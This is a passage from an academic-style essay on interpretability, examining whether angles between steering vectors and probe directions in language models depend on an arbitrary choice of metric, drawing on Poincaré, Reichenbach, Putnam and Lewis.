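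A small difference also does not prove equivalence. With 100 independent outputs in each condition, an estimated d of 0.12 would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.16 to 0.40. Showing equivalence would require the whole interval to lie within the negligible range. In one set of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits, but more noise should normally make d smaller, because d divides by the standard deviation.

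Other papers better support their narrower conclusion that successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Wang and colleagues found that most displacements barely change GPT-2's next-token distribution, so many different vectors should have similar effects. The direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from likely and unlikely text containing no factual claims also changed truth labels.

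### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Two features can have a zero inner product and still not be independent under intervention. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) show this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a study of how models decline harmful requests. They found several directions that influence refusal, where earlier work had proposed one. Some of these directions were orthogonal, yet intervening on one still affected another. Many researchers treat orthogonality as evidence that two features are separate. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states that features can be changed independently only if their inner product is zero.

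Nonlinear layers can make the effect of removing one direction depend on whether another has been removed, even when the two are orthogonal. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) and the activation is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Setting h₂ to 0 lowers the output to 0. But if h₁ is already 0, the output is 0 for any h₂ between 0 and 1, so setting h₂ to 0 has no effect. Choosing another inner product would not change this, because the interaction comes from the neuron and not from the angle between the axes.

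Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if intervening on either one does not affect the other, including through nonlinear effects in later layers. This tests how the rest of the network uses each direction, which cosine similarity does not measure. They found several refusal directions that meet the criterion and concluded that more than one mechanism produces refusals.

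Near-orthogonality can still limit side effects. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves this under certain assumptions, including that activations are sparse sums of features whose values are independent and average zero. Character traits may not meet these conditions. Because a general definition of independence is hard to find, *Parasite Features* (2026) offers two conditions that should usually be sufficient for it: the features are unrelated in the training data, and moving along one direction doesn't affect the decision that the other controls. It adds that a model may normally offset interactions between two directions, so an intervention could reveal an interaction that ordinary text does not.

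### Why word pairs cannot express sycophancy

The causal inner product covers only concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, which limits what would otherwise seem a principled way to compare such traits. Nguyen and Leng point out that no single token makes "The earth is flat" false. A pair of tokens can also be ambiguous. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in sex, first letter and rank in a pack of cards.

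Sycophancy raises a further problem because it depends on how an answer relates to what the user believes. Suppose a model's own answer to a multiple-choice question is D, but the user prefers A. The unembedding vector of the sycophantic token minus that of the candid one is γ(A) − γ(D). If the two answers are swapped, the difference is γ(D) − γ(A), which points the opposite way. The definition requires all such differences to be positive multiples of one vector, so sycophancy has no unembedding direction under any inner product.

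One way round this is to ask the model about the text. Marks and Tegmark prompted the model to write "TRUE" or "FALSE" after a statement, and one could likewise ask whether an answer is sycophantic and compare "yes" with "no". The log odds of these tokens are linear in the final context embedding. But they measure how the model labels a text, and a model that recognises sycophancy may still behave sycophantically.

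Nor can an analyst simply replace tokens with whole responses. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each in the context of the tokens before it. Once two responses diverge, their contexts differ too, so the softmax totals no longer cancel. The log ratio between the responses is then no longer a dot product between one context embedding and a fixed difference vector. An extension of the causal inner product to sycophancy would therefore have to define at least four things:

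- **Counterfactual responses.** These would differ in sycophancy but not in length, tone or other traits. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) calls building such pairs a significant challenge even for simpler concepts, and reuses the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues. Lee and colleagues add that some features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, have no natural opposite.
- **A reading of the concept from an activation.** One candidate is the derivative of the log ratio between two responses with respect to the activation. This is a probe, but it can change with the prompt.
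- **Which concepts are separable from sycophancy.** Politeness may be, but honesty is doubtful. In the dataset of Ying and colleagues, every sycophantic answer is also a lie, so one of the four combinations never occurs.
- **A distribution of responses.** Park and colleagues average over a finite vocabulary. There is no comparable list of responses, and different samples would give different covariances.

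Nguyen and Leng avoid most of these requirements by defining a concept as a unit vector in an abstract space and estimating it from differences between activations. This definition covers truthfulness and could cover sycophancy. But it drops causal separability, which was the reason for requiring particular concepts to be orthogonal. The analyst must then choose the map between the abstract space and the activations. Nguyen and Leng try both the identity map and whitening.

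## Whether choosing a metric removes the arbitrariness or moves it

Every metric that researchers have proposed settles some angles that the default dot product leaves open, but also requires a further choice, such as a sample of texts, a weighting of tokens or a context. A critic could therefore say that choosing a metric only moves the arbitrariness. Whether that is right depends on what "arbitrary" means. People use the word for redundant coordinates, dependence on a purpose and real underdetermination, and a suitable metric completely removes the first of these problems.

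### Redundancy, purpose and underdetermination

A model's coordinates are partly arbitrary. At the softmax, for example, stretching an axis and compensating elsewhere changes cosines under the standard dot product but not the model's outputs. The causal inner product, the inverse covariance of the activations and the Fisher metric all change with the coordinates, so each gives the same cosines in every equivalent version of the model. Choosing any of them therefore removes this arbitrariness rather than moving it, which an analyst can confirm by reparametrising a model and repeating the calculation. But all three metrics pass, so this test can't be used to choose between them.

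These metrics also serve different purposes, so a difference in their results doesn't make the choice between them arbitrary. The inverse-covariance metric compares two probes by how closely their readings agree on a set of texts, while the Fisher metric compares two displacements by how they change the next-token probabilities. A cosine near 1 under one metric therefore doesn't contradict a cosine near 0 under the other.

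Analysts face underdetermination when they agree on the question and on what a good answer requires but still get conflicting answers. The causal inner product has this problem. Both weightings of the four royal words made the separable concepts orthogonal, but they gave different cosines between male⇒female and king⇒reine. If the analyst asks only how similar those two concepts are under an inner product that respects separability, both cosines are correct.

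If two analysts choose different matrices for the inner product, they can check whether their purposes differ by writing down their questions without mentioning a matrix. If the questions differ and each determines its own matrix, the disagreement was about purpose. If both matrices fit the same question, the question leaves the choice underdetermined. The analysts can then make the question more specific, for instance by weighting words by their frequency in English text, but this settles the choice only if they have a reason for the added detail other than the matrix it selects.

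| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who supplies the missing choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean metric in the stored coordinates | All lengths and angles for one set of weights | Whether to read activations before or after the learned scales; why to prefer it to other metrics that survive rotation | The analyst; the engineers who chose the architecture and optimiser |
| Inverse covariance of the activations | Angles that agree across equivalent models | Which texts to average over; how to treat directions that hardly vary | The analyst |
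| Causal inner product | Right angles between separable concepts, if its assumptions hold | The relative lengths of concepts; how much each token counts | The analyst; the designers of the tokeniser |
| Fisher metric at the softmax | The length of a small step, from its effect on the next token | The context; how to group outputs; which KL divergence to use for large steps | The analyst |
| Fisher metric pulled back to a hidden layer | The same, for steps at that layer | The same choices, plus a reference metric for steps that barely affect the next token | The analyst |

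Most of the entries in the third column depend on the analyst's purpose. For example, an analyst who cares about medical advice has a good reason to average over medical texts. But researchers have not yet stated a purpose that determines the relative lengths of concepts or the reference metric.

### Reporting only invariants

Researchers can avoid choosing a metric by reporting only quantities that every allowed reparametrisation preserves. Cain comes close to this view, but he also allows quantities measured in explicitly chosen coordinates, and he counts whitening as one such choice. Yao and colleagues allow any quantity, as long as the researcher states which transformations preserve it and these include every transformation the architecture permits.

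The argument for invariants is that if a number differs between two sets of weights that compute the same function, it can't be a property of the function. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about scientific theories in *Realism and Reason* (1977), where he considers a world that consists of a single straight line. In one description the line contains points, while in another it contains only segments, and "point" is shorthand for a set of segments that shrink towards a place. If both descriptions are correct, a sentence that is true in one and false in the other is true only relative to a description.

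Putnam worried that very little would stay the same across different descriptions of a world. Even the number of objects in his example depends on the description, because a third version contains only segments with rational end points, and there are far fewer of those. By contrast, a change of basis in a language model preserves output probabilities, probe readings, spans and parallel differences between words.

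Some useful claims still depend on the metric. Suppose a researcher estimates directions for 20 human values and wants to know whether they occupy only five dimensions. The exact dimension of their span does not depend on the metric, but noise in the estimates will almost always make it 20. To get a smaller number, the researcher has to decide when a leftover component is small enough to ignore, which requires a metric. In the audit by Yao and colleagues, exact rank stays the same under any affine transformation, rank with a threshold relative to the largest component stays the same only under similarities, and rank with an absolute threshold stays the same only under isometries.

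Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest group of transformations that preserves it. The researcher has to discover that group rather than choose it, which is a reply to critics who might say that the choice of metric has become a choice of transformations.

A requirement to report only invariants still allows researchers to report angles if they name everything used to compute them, but it doesn't determine which angles are worth reporting. A cosine under the causal inner product is an invariant if the token list and its weights count as part of what it describes. The same is true of a whitened cosine and its sample of texts.

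### Letting the model's use of its vectors decide

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues argue that the geometry of a representation should reflect how the model uses it, which gives a reason to prefer one metric. Two vectors should count as close if they produce similar outputs. This is persuasive at the softmax, because a context embedding affects the next token only through the probabilities it produces. A difference between two embeddings that leaves every probability the same therefore has no effect on that token.

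A network uses its middle-layer activations in several ways, and each suggests its own metric. An attention head compares keys with queries, RMSNorm responds to Euclidean length, and the activation at one position affects later tokens as well as the next one. Yao and colleagues' distance between keys, for example, measures changes in attention scores but not the resulting changes in the output. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the middle layers to future research.

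Even at the softmax, how the model uses a vector doesn't determine every choice the analyst has to make. Park and colleagues say it is generally unclear what makes a probe ideal, and they assume the analyst already has one. The analyst also has to list which tokens form counterfactual pairs, since that list defines what counts as a side effect.

The KL divergence doesn't define a unique halfway point between two contexts either. As in the example of the black dog and the white dog, one direction of the divergence favours outputs that suit both contexts, which Park and colleagues compare to AND, while the other gives a mixture of the two, which they compare to OR. Which one an analyst needs depends on the purpose.

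The proposal moves some of the arbitrariness to places where errors have measurable consequences. Two analysts who disagree about a regulariser can steer with each version and compare the changes in probability. By contrast, no experiment can settle a disagreement about whether two directions are at right angles if neither analyst has specified a metric.

### Taking the actual weights at face value

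Training produces one set of weights, and those are the weights a company deploys. On this view, the Euclidean cosine between two vectors in the deployed model is a fact about that model, even though it could be different in an equivalent reparametrised model. In some software, the stored coordinates also affect what the system does. KeyDiff, for instance, uses cosines to choose which keys to discard.

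Yao and colleagues accept that such facts exist. But they require stability across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion, and they say researchers rarely meet this requirement.

How much this matters depends on the claim. An auditor who flags activations with a high cosine to a "deception" direction can test that monitor on the deployed model alone, but a paper which concludes that language models represent honesty and kindness at right angles needs a second training run. The evidence on stability is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders often learn different features when only the seed changes, while Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation transfers steering directions between models almost as well as the best linear map.

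A Euclidean cosine that is stable across training runs wouldn't by itself justify the Euclidean metric. If every run uses Adam in the same coordinates, any effect of Adam on the axes will recur, so the stable cosine could reflect the optimiser instead of a relation between the concepts. The same weights also determine the whitened cosine between the two vectors, so examining the weights gives the analyst a value for every metric but no reason to prefer one.

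### Poincaré and Reichenbach on physical geometry

Perhaps no metric is correct and the choice is a convention. The mathematician Henri Poincaré defended this view of physical space in *Science and Hypothesis*, arguing that the axioms of geometry are "disguised definitions" rather than truths of reason or results of experiment. Suppose astronomers found that light from distant stars doesn't behave as Euclidean geometry predicts. They could give up Euclidean geometry, or keep it and say that light doesn't travel in straight lines. No experiment would force either choice, so one geometry can be more convenient than another but not more true.

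Poincaré argues that experiments can show how bodies relate to one another, but not how they relate to space. He compares the opposite view to trying to work out a captain's age by measuring every piece of wood in the ship. Applied to language models, his argument would be that experiments can show how activations relate to outputs, but that no number of experiments can determine an angle.

In *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1958) explains where the freedom to choose a metric comes from. He imagines a glass surface that is flat except for a hump in the middle. Light from above casts the shadows of everything on the glass onto a flat plane below. People live on both surfaces, and an unknown force stretches or shrinks the bodies and measuring rods of those on the plane to match the shadows. They get the same measurements as the people on the glass, so they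 conclude that they live on a surface with a hump.

If heat caused the distortion, the people on the plane could detect it, because copper and wooden rods expand by different amounts. They couldn't detect a force that acts on all materials alike and can't be blocked by any wall. Reichenbach concludes that the question of whether two distant rods are equal in length has no answer until someone defines equality, for example by stipulating that moving a solid rod doesn't change its length.

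Stretching the context embeddings and compensating in the unembedding vectors resembles this undetectable force, because it changes every vector in the space without changing any output. RMSNorm is like the copper and wooden rods, because no later layer can compensate for how it responds to an uneven stretch.

Reichenbach nevertheless rejected Poincaré's conclusion. In *The Philosophical Significance of the Theory of Relativity*, he argues that the choice of geometry is arbitrary only until someone defines equal length, after which measurement decides which geometry holds. Similarly, it is a physical fact that Chicago is to the left of New York as seen from Washington, though the statement may look like a convention if the viewpoint is left out.

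The same reply applies to feature directions. The claim that English⇒French and French⇒Spanish are similar is incomplete until we specify an inner product. One complete version is that they have a large inner product under the inverse covariance of LLaMA-2's unembedding vectors, which could have turned out to be false. Reichenbach also warns that a simpler description isn't a truer one. The identity matrix is the simplest M to write down, but that is no evidence that it measures how concepts are related.

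He also accepted a limit on the freedom to choose. If a spherical universe is described in Euclidean terms, a light signal can cross an infinite distance in a finite time, so anyone who insists on normal causation must reject that description. Similarly, anyone who insists on the same answer for equivalent models must reject the default dot product at the softmax.

The parallel with physical geometry fails because researchers have no equivalent of solid bodies in activation space. Poincaré wrote that without solid bodies there would be no geometry, and measurements made with ordinary solid bodies agree well enough to make one definition of length convenient for almost everyone. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that the Fisher metric is far from a multiple of the Euclidean one.

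The other difference is that the choice of metric affects interventions. Two descriptions of Reichenbach's plane state the same facts, and switching between them changes nothing on the plane. But projecting out a displacement is a different operation under different metrics. In the earlier deletion example, the choice of metric changed the odds of "queen" against "king", so it affects the outputs even if analysts call it a convention.

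How much is conventional also depends on the theory, as Weatherall and Manchak (2014) show for physics in *The Geometry of Conventionality*. They ask whether one geometry can always be exchanged for another by adding a force, in the ordinary sense of something that accelerates bodies, and find that it can in Newtonian gravitation but not in relativity. Reichenbach's recipe defines the force field as the difference between two metrics. Weatherall and Manchak construct a path along which the two metrics coincide, so the field is zero, but a particle on that path accelerates according to one of them. The field therefore can't account for the acceleration. In neural networks, how much is conventional similarly varies between components. The softmax can absorb any invertible change, while a residual stream with RMSNorm can absorb little more than rotations. A conventionalist therefore has to argue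 the case separately for each component.

### Is a metric "just more theory"?

Putnam's main argument in *Realism and Reason* more closely matches the complaint that every fix needs another fix. He considers a perfect scientific theory, which is consistent and agrees with every observation. By logic, some collection of objects makes all the theory's sentences true, and this collection can have exactly as many members as the world has objects. We can then pair each member with an object in the world, and reinterpret each word to refer to the partners of whatever it referred to before. The theory is now true of the world, whatever the world is like. Putnam asks what could make this interpretation wrong. If someone answers that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to say "cat", he replies that "causes" needs an interpretation just as much as "cat" does.

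The same trick works for inner products. An analyst can declare any d concepts with linearly independent directions unrelated, then choose an M that makes those directions orthogonal. This makes the theory true whatever the model has learned, because the analyst chose the interpretation afterwards.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that Putnam treats every constraint on interpretation as "just more theory". Lewis distinguishes conforming to a constraint from making a statement of that constraint come true. If words refer to their causes, an acceptable interpretation must link "cat" to what actually causes its use, not just reinterpret "causes" so that the sentence about causes comes out true.

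If an analyst chooses M to make separable concepts orthogonal, their orthogonality is guaranteed. The analyst can instead compute M as Cov(γ)⁻¹ from the vocabulary and then check separable concepts that played no part in the calculation, which may turn out not to be orthogonal. How an analyst arrived at a metric therefore matters as much as the angles it gives.

The constraint Lewis suggests is that some things are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to, because they follow real divisions in nature. Silver things form a more natural class than green things, and both classes are far more natural than a random assortment. An interpretation also has to make most of what people say true. Some indeterminacy remains, but Lewis calls it moderate because the surviving interpretations have much in common.

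One could call a metric eligible if it describes something the network computes or something that happens when the network runs. Euclidean length in the residual stream would qualify, as would the Fisher metric and the covariance of the activations, while an M tuned to 27 chosen concepts would not. This reduces infinitely many metrics to a handful, but the remaining indeterminacy isn't moderate in Lewis's sense, because the eligible metrics can give very different results for the same pair of vectors.

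Lewis links a class's eligibility to its definition. The longer the chain of definitions needed to reach the class from the basic properties of physics, the less natural it is. This standard is hard to apply to inner products, because the length of their definitions depends on the coordinates. The inner product with the identity matrix has the shortest definition in one set of coordinates, but after a stretch by A its matrix is A⁻ᵀA⁻¹, and the identity matrix defines a different inner product. Lewis can start from the properties of physics because they don't depend on the language people use. The stored coordinates at the softmax don't provide a similar starting point, because an equivalent model could have used others.

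Putnam's doubt is also much more radical than any that researchers face here, because it covers the reference of every word at once, including the words in any proposed solution. People who study language models already know what "French", "next token" and "covariance" mean, and they can run the code that computes a metric without settling what an angle in activation space is. Lewis illustrates this easier situation with a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The new name gets its meaning from words that already have one. Questions about a metric therefore end with a sample of texts or a list of tokens that anyone can inspect.

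### Which claims about goals need a metric

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional activation space and researchers have found four vectors in it:

- a displacement (1, 0) that makes its answers more honest;
- a probe (1, −0.8) that reads honesty;
- a displacement (0.5, 1) that makes its answers kinder;
- a probe (0, 1) that reads kindness.

The table gives some comparisons, before and after a reparametrisation that stretches the second axis by two.

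| Quantity | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two displacements | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Cosine between the honesty probe and the honesty displacement | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Change in the honesty reading after adding the honesty displacement | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the honesty reading after adding the kindness displacement | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Change in the kindness reading after adding the honesty displacement | 0 | 0 |

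Changing the inner product changes the cosines but not the probe readings, because applying a probe to a displacement needs no inner product. The positive cosine between the displacements suggests that honesty and kindness go together, but adding the kindness displacement lowers the honesty reading.

Now consider the claim that the probe and the displacement for a value are one direction. They belong to different spaces, so the claim means that some inner product converts one into the other, or Mv = w. If so, w·v = vᵀMv, which must be positive. Conversely, whenever w·v is positive, a suitable M exists:

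M = wwᵀ / (w·v) + P,

where P is any symmetric matrix for which uᵀPu is zero when u is a multiple of v and positive otherwise. For a single value, then, the claim is true under some metric whenever adding the displacement raises the probe's reading. The small cosines between value probes and steering directions in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* therefore don't show that detection and control occupy different subspaces. If those cosines are positive, some inner product makes each probe match its own steering direction exactly.

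The claim rules out more when it covers several values at once. If a single M converts both displacements into their probes, then the honesty probe's reading of the kindness displacement must equal the kindness probe's reading of the honesty displacement, because both are v₁ᵀMv₂. In the example, these readings are −0.3 and 0. Rescaling the probes could correct a difference in size, but it can't make a zero reading nonzero, so no inner product can match both pairs.

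Researchers could run this test on real models. For 20 values, they would apply every probe to every displacement and check whether rescaling the rows of the resulting 20 × 20 table makes it symmetric. The test is demanding because symmetry imposes 190 equations and rescaling provides only 19 adjustable ratios. If the rescaled table is still far from symmetric, detection and control differ under every metric. If it is symmetric and positive definite, a single metric makes detection and control agree for all 20 values.

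The same approach sorts other claims about what a model values.

| Claim | Does it need a metric? | What the researcher must state |
|---|---|---|
| This probe separates honest answers from dishonest ones | No | The probe, the layer and the texts |
| Adding this displacement makes the model more honest | No | The displacement, the layer, the prompts and the measure of honesty |
| Steering towards kindness lowers the honesty reading | No | The displacement and the probe |
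| The honesty probe and the honesty displacement are one direction | Yes | The inner product |
| Honesty and kindness are unrelated because their directions are orthogonal | Yes | The inner product and a random baseline |
| The honesty vector is longer than the kindness vector | Yes | The inner product |
| No linear probe can find honesty in these activations | No | The texts and the labels |
| Projection has removed honesty and nothing else | Yes | The inner product and the measure of other changes |

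Stating the displacement requires giving the whole vector, not just a steering coefficient. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of two common methods, Contrastive Activation Addition rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours, though not across layers, while Activation Addition does not rescale them. A coefficient of 2 can therefore specify different interventions in the two methods. Comparing two vectors "at equal strength" again requires a metric, unless researchers match them by their effect on the target behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did.

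The claim that a researcher has fully removed a value combines several claims, only some of which depend on a metric. Checking whether any linear probe can still find the value means comparing group means, which requires no metric. Neither does checking whether the value still affects the model's behaviour. But projecting out a direction requires an inner product, and so does the usual measure of how small the edit was. Even a successful projection can leave nonlinear traces of the value.

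Claims that need no metric can still fail to show that a model has a goal. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. None of these conditions involves an inner product, and mutual information, his measure of information, stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates.

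A successful probe establishes only the first condition. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets even if its owner uses it only to mop up milk. Steering experiments can provide evidence for the other conditions if the behaviour changes in a way that fits what the state is supposed to represent. But Yetman's account covers only representations of how things are, not those that specify how things should be. A model could meet all four conditions for representing honesty because it tracks whether a text is honest, and still have no tendency to answer honestly.
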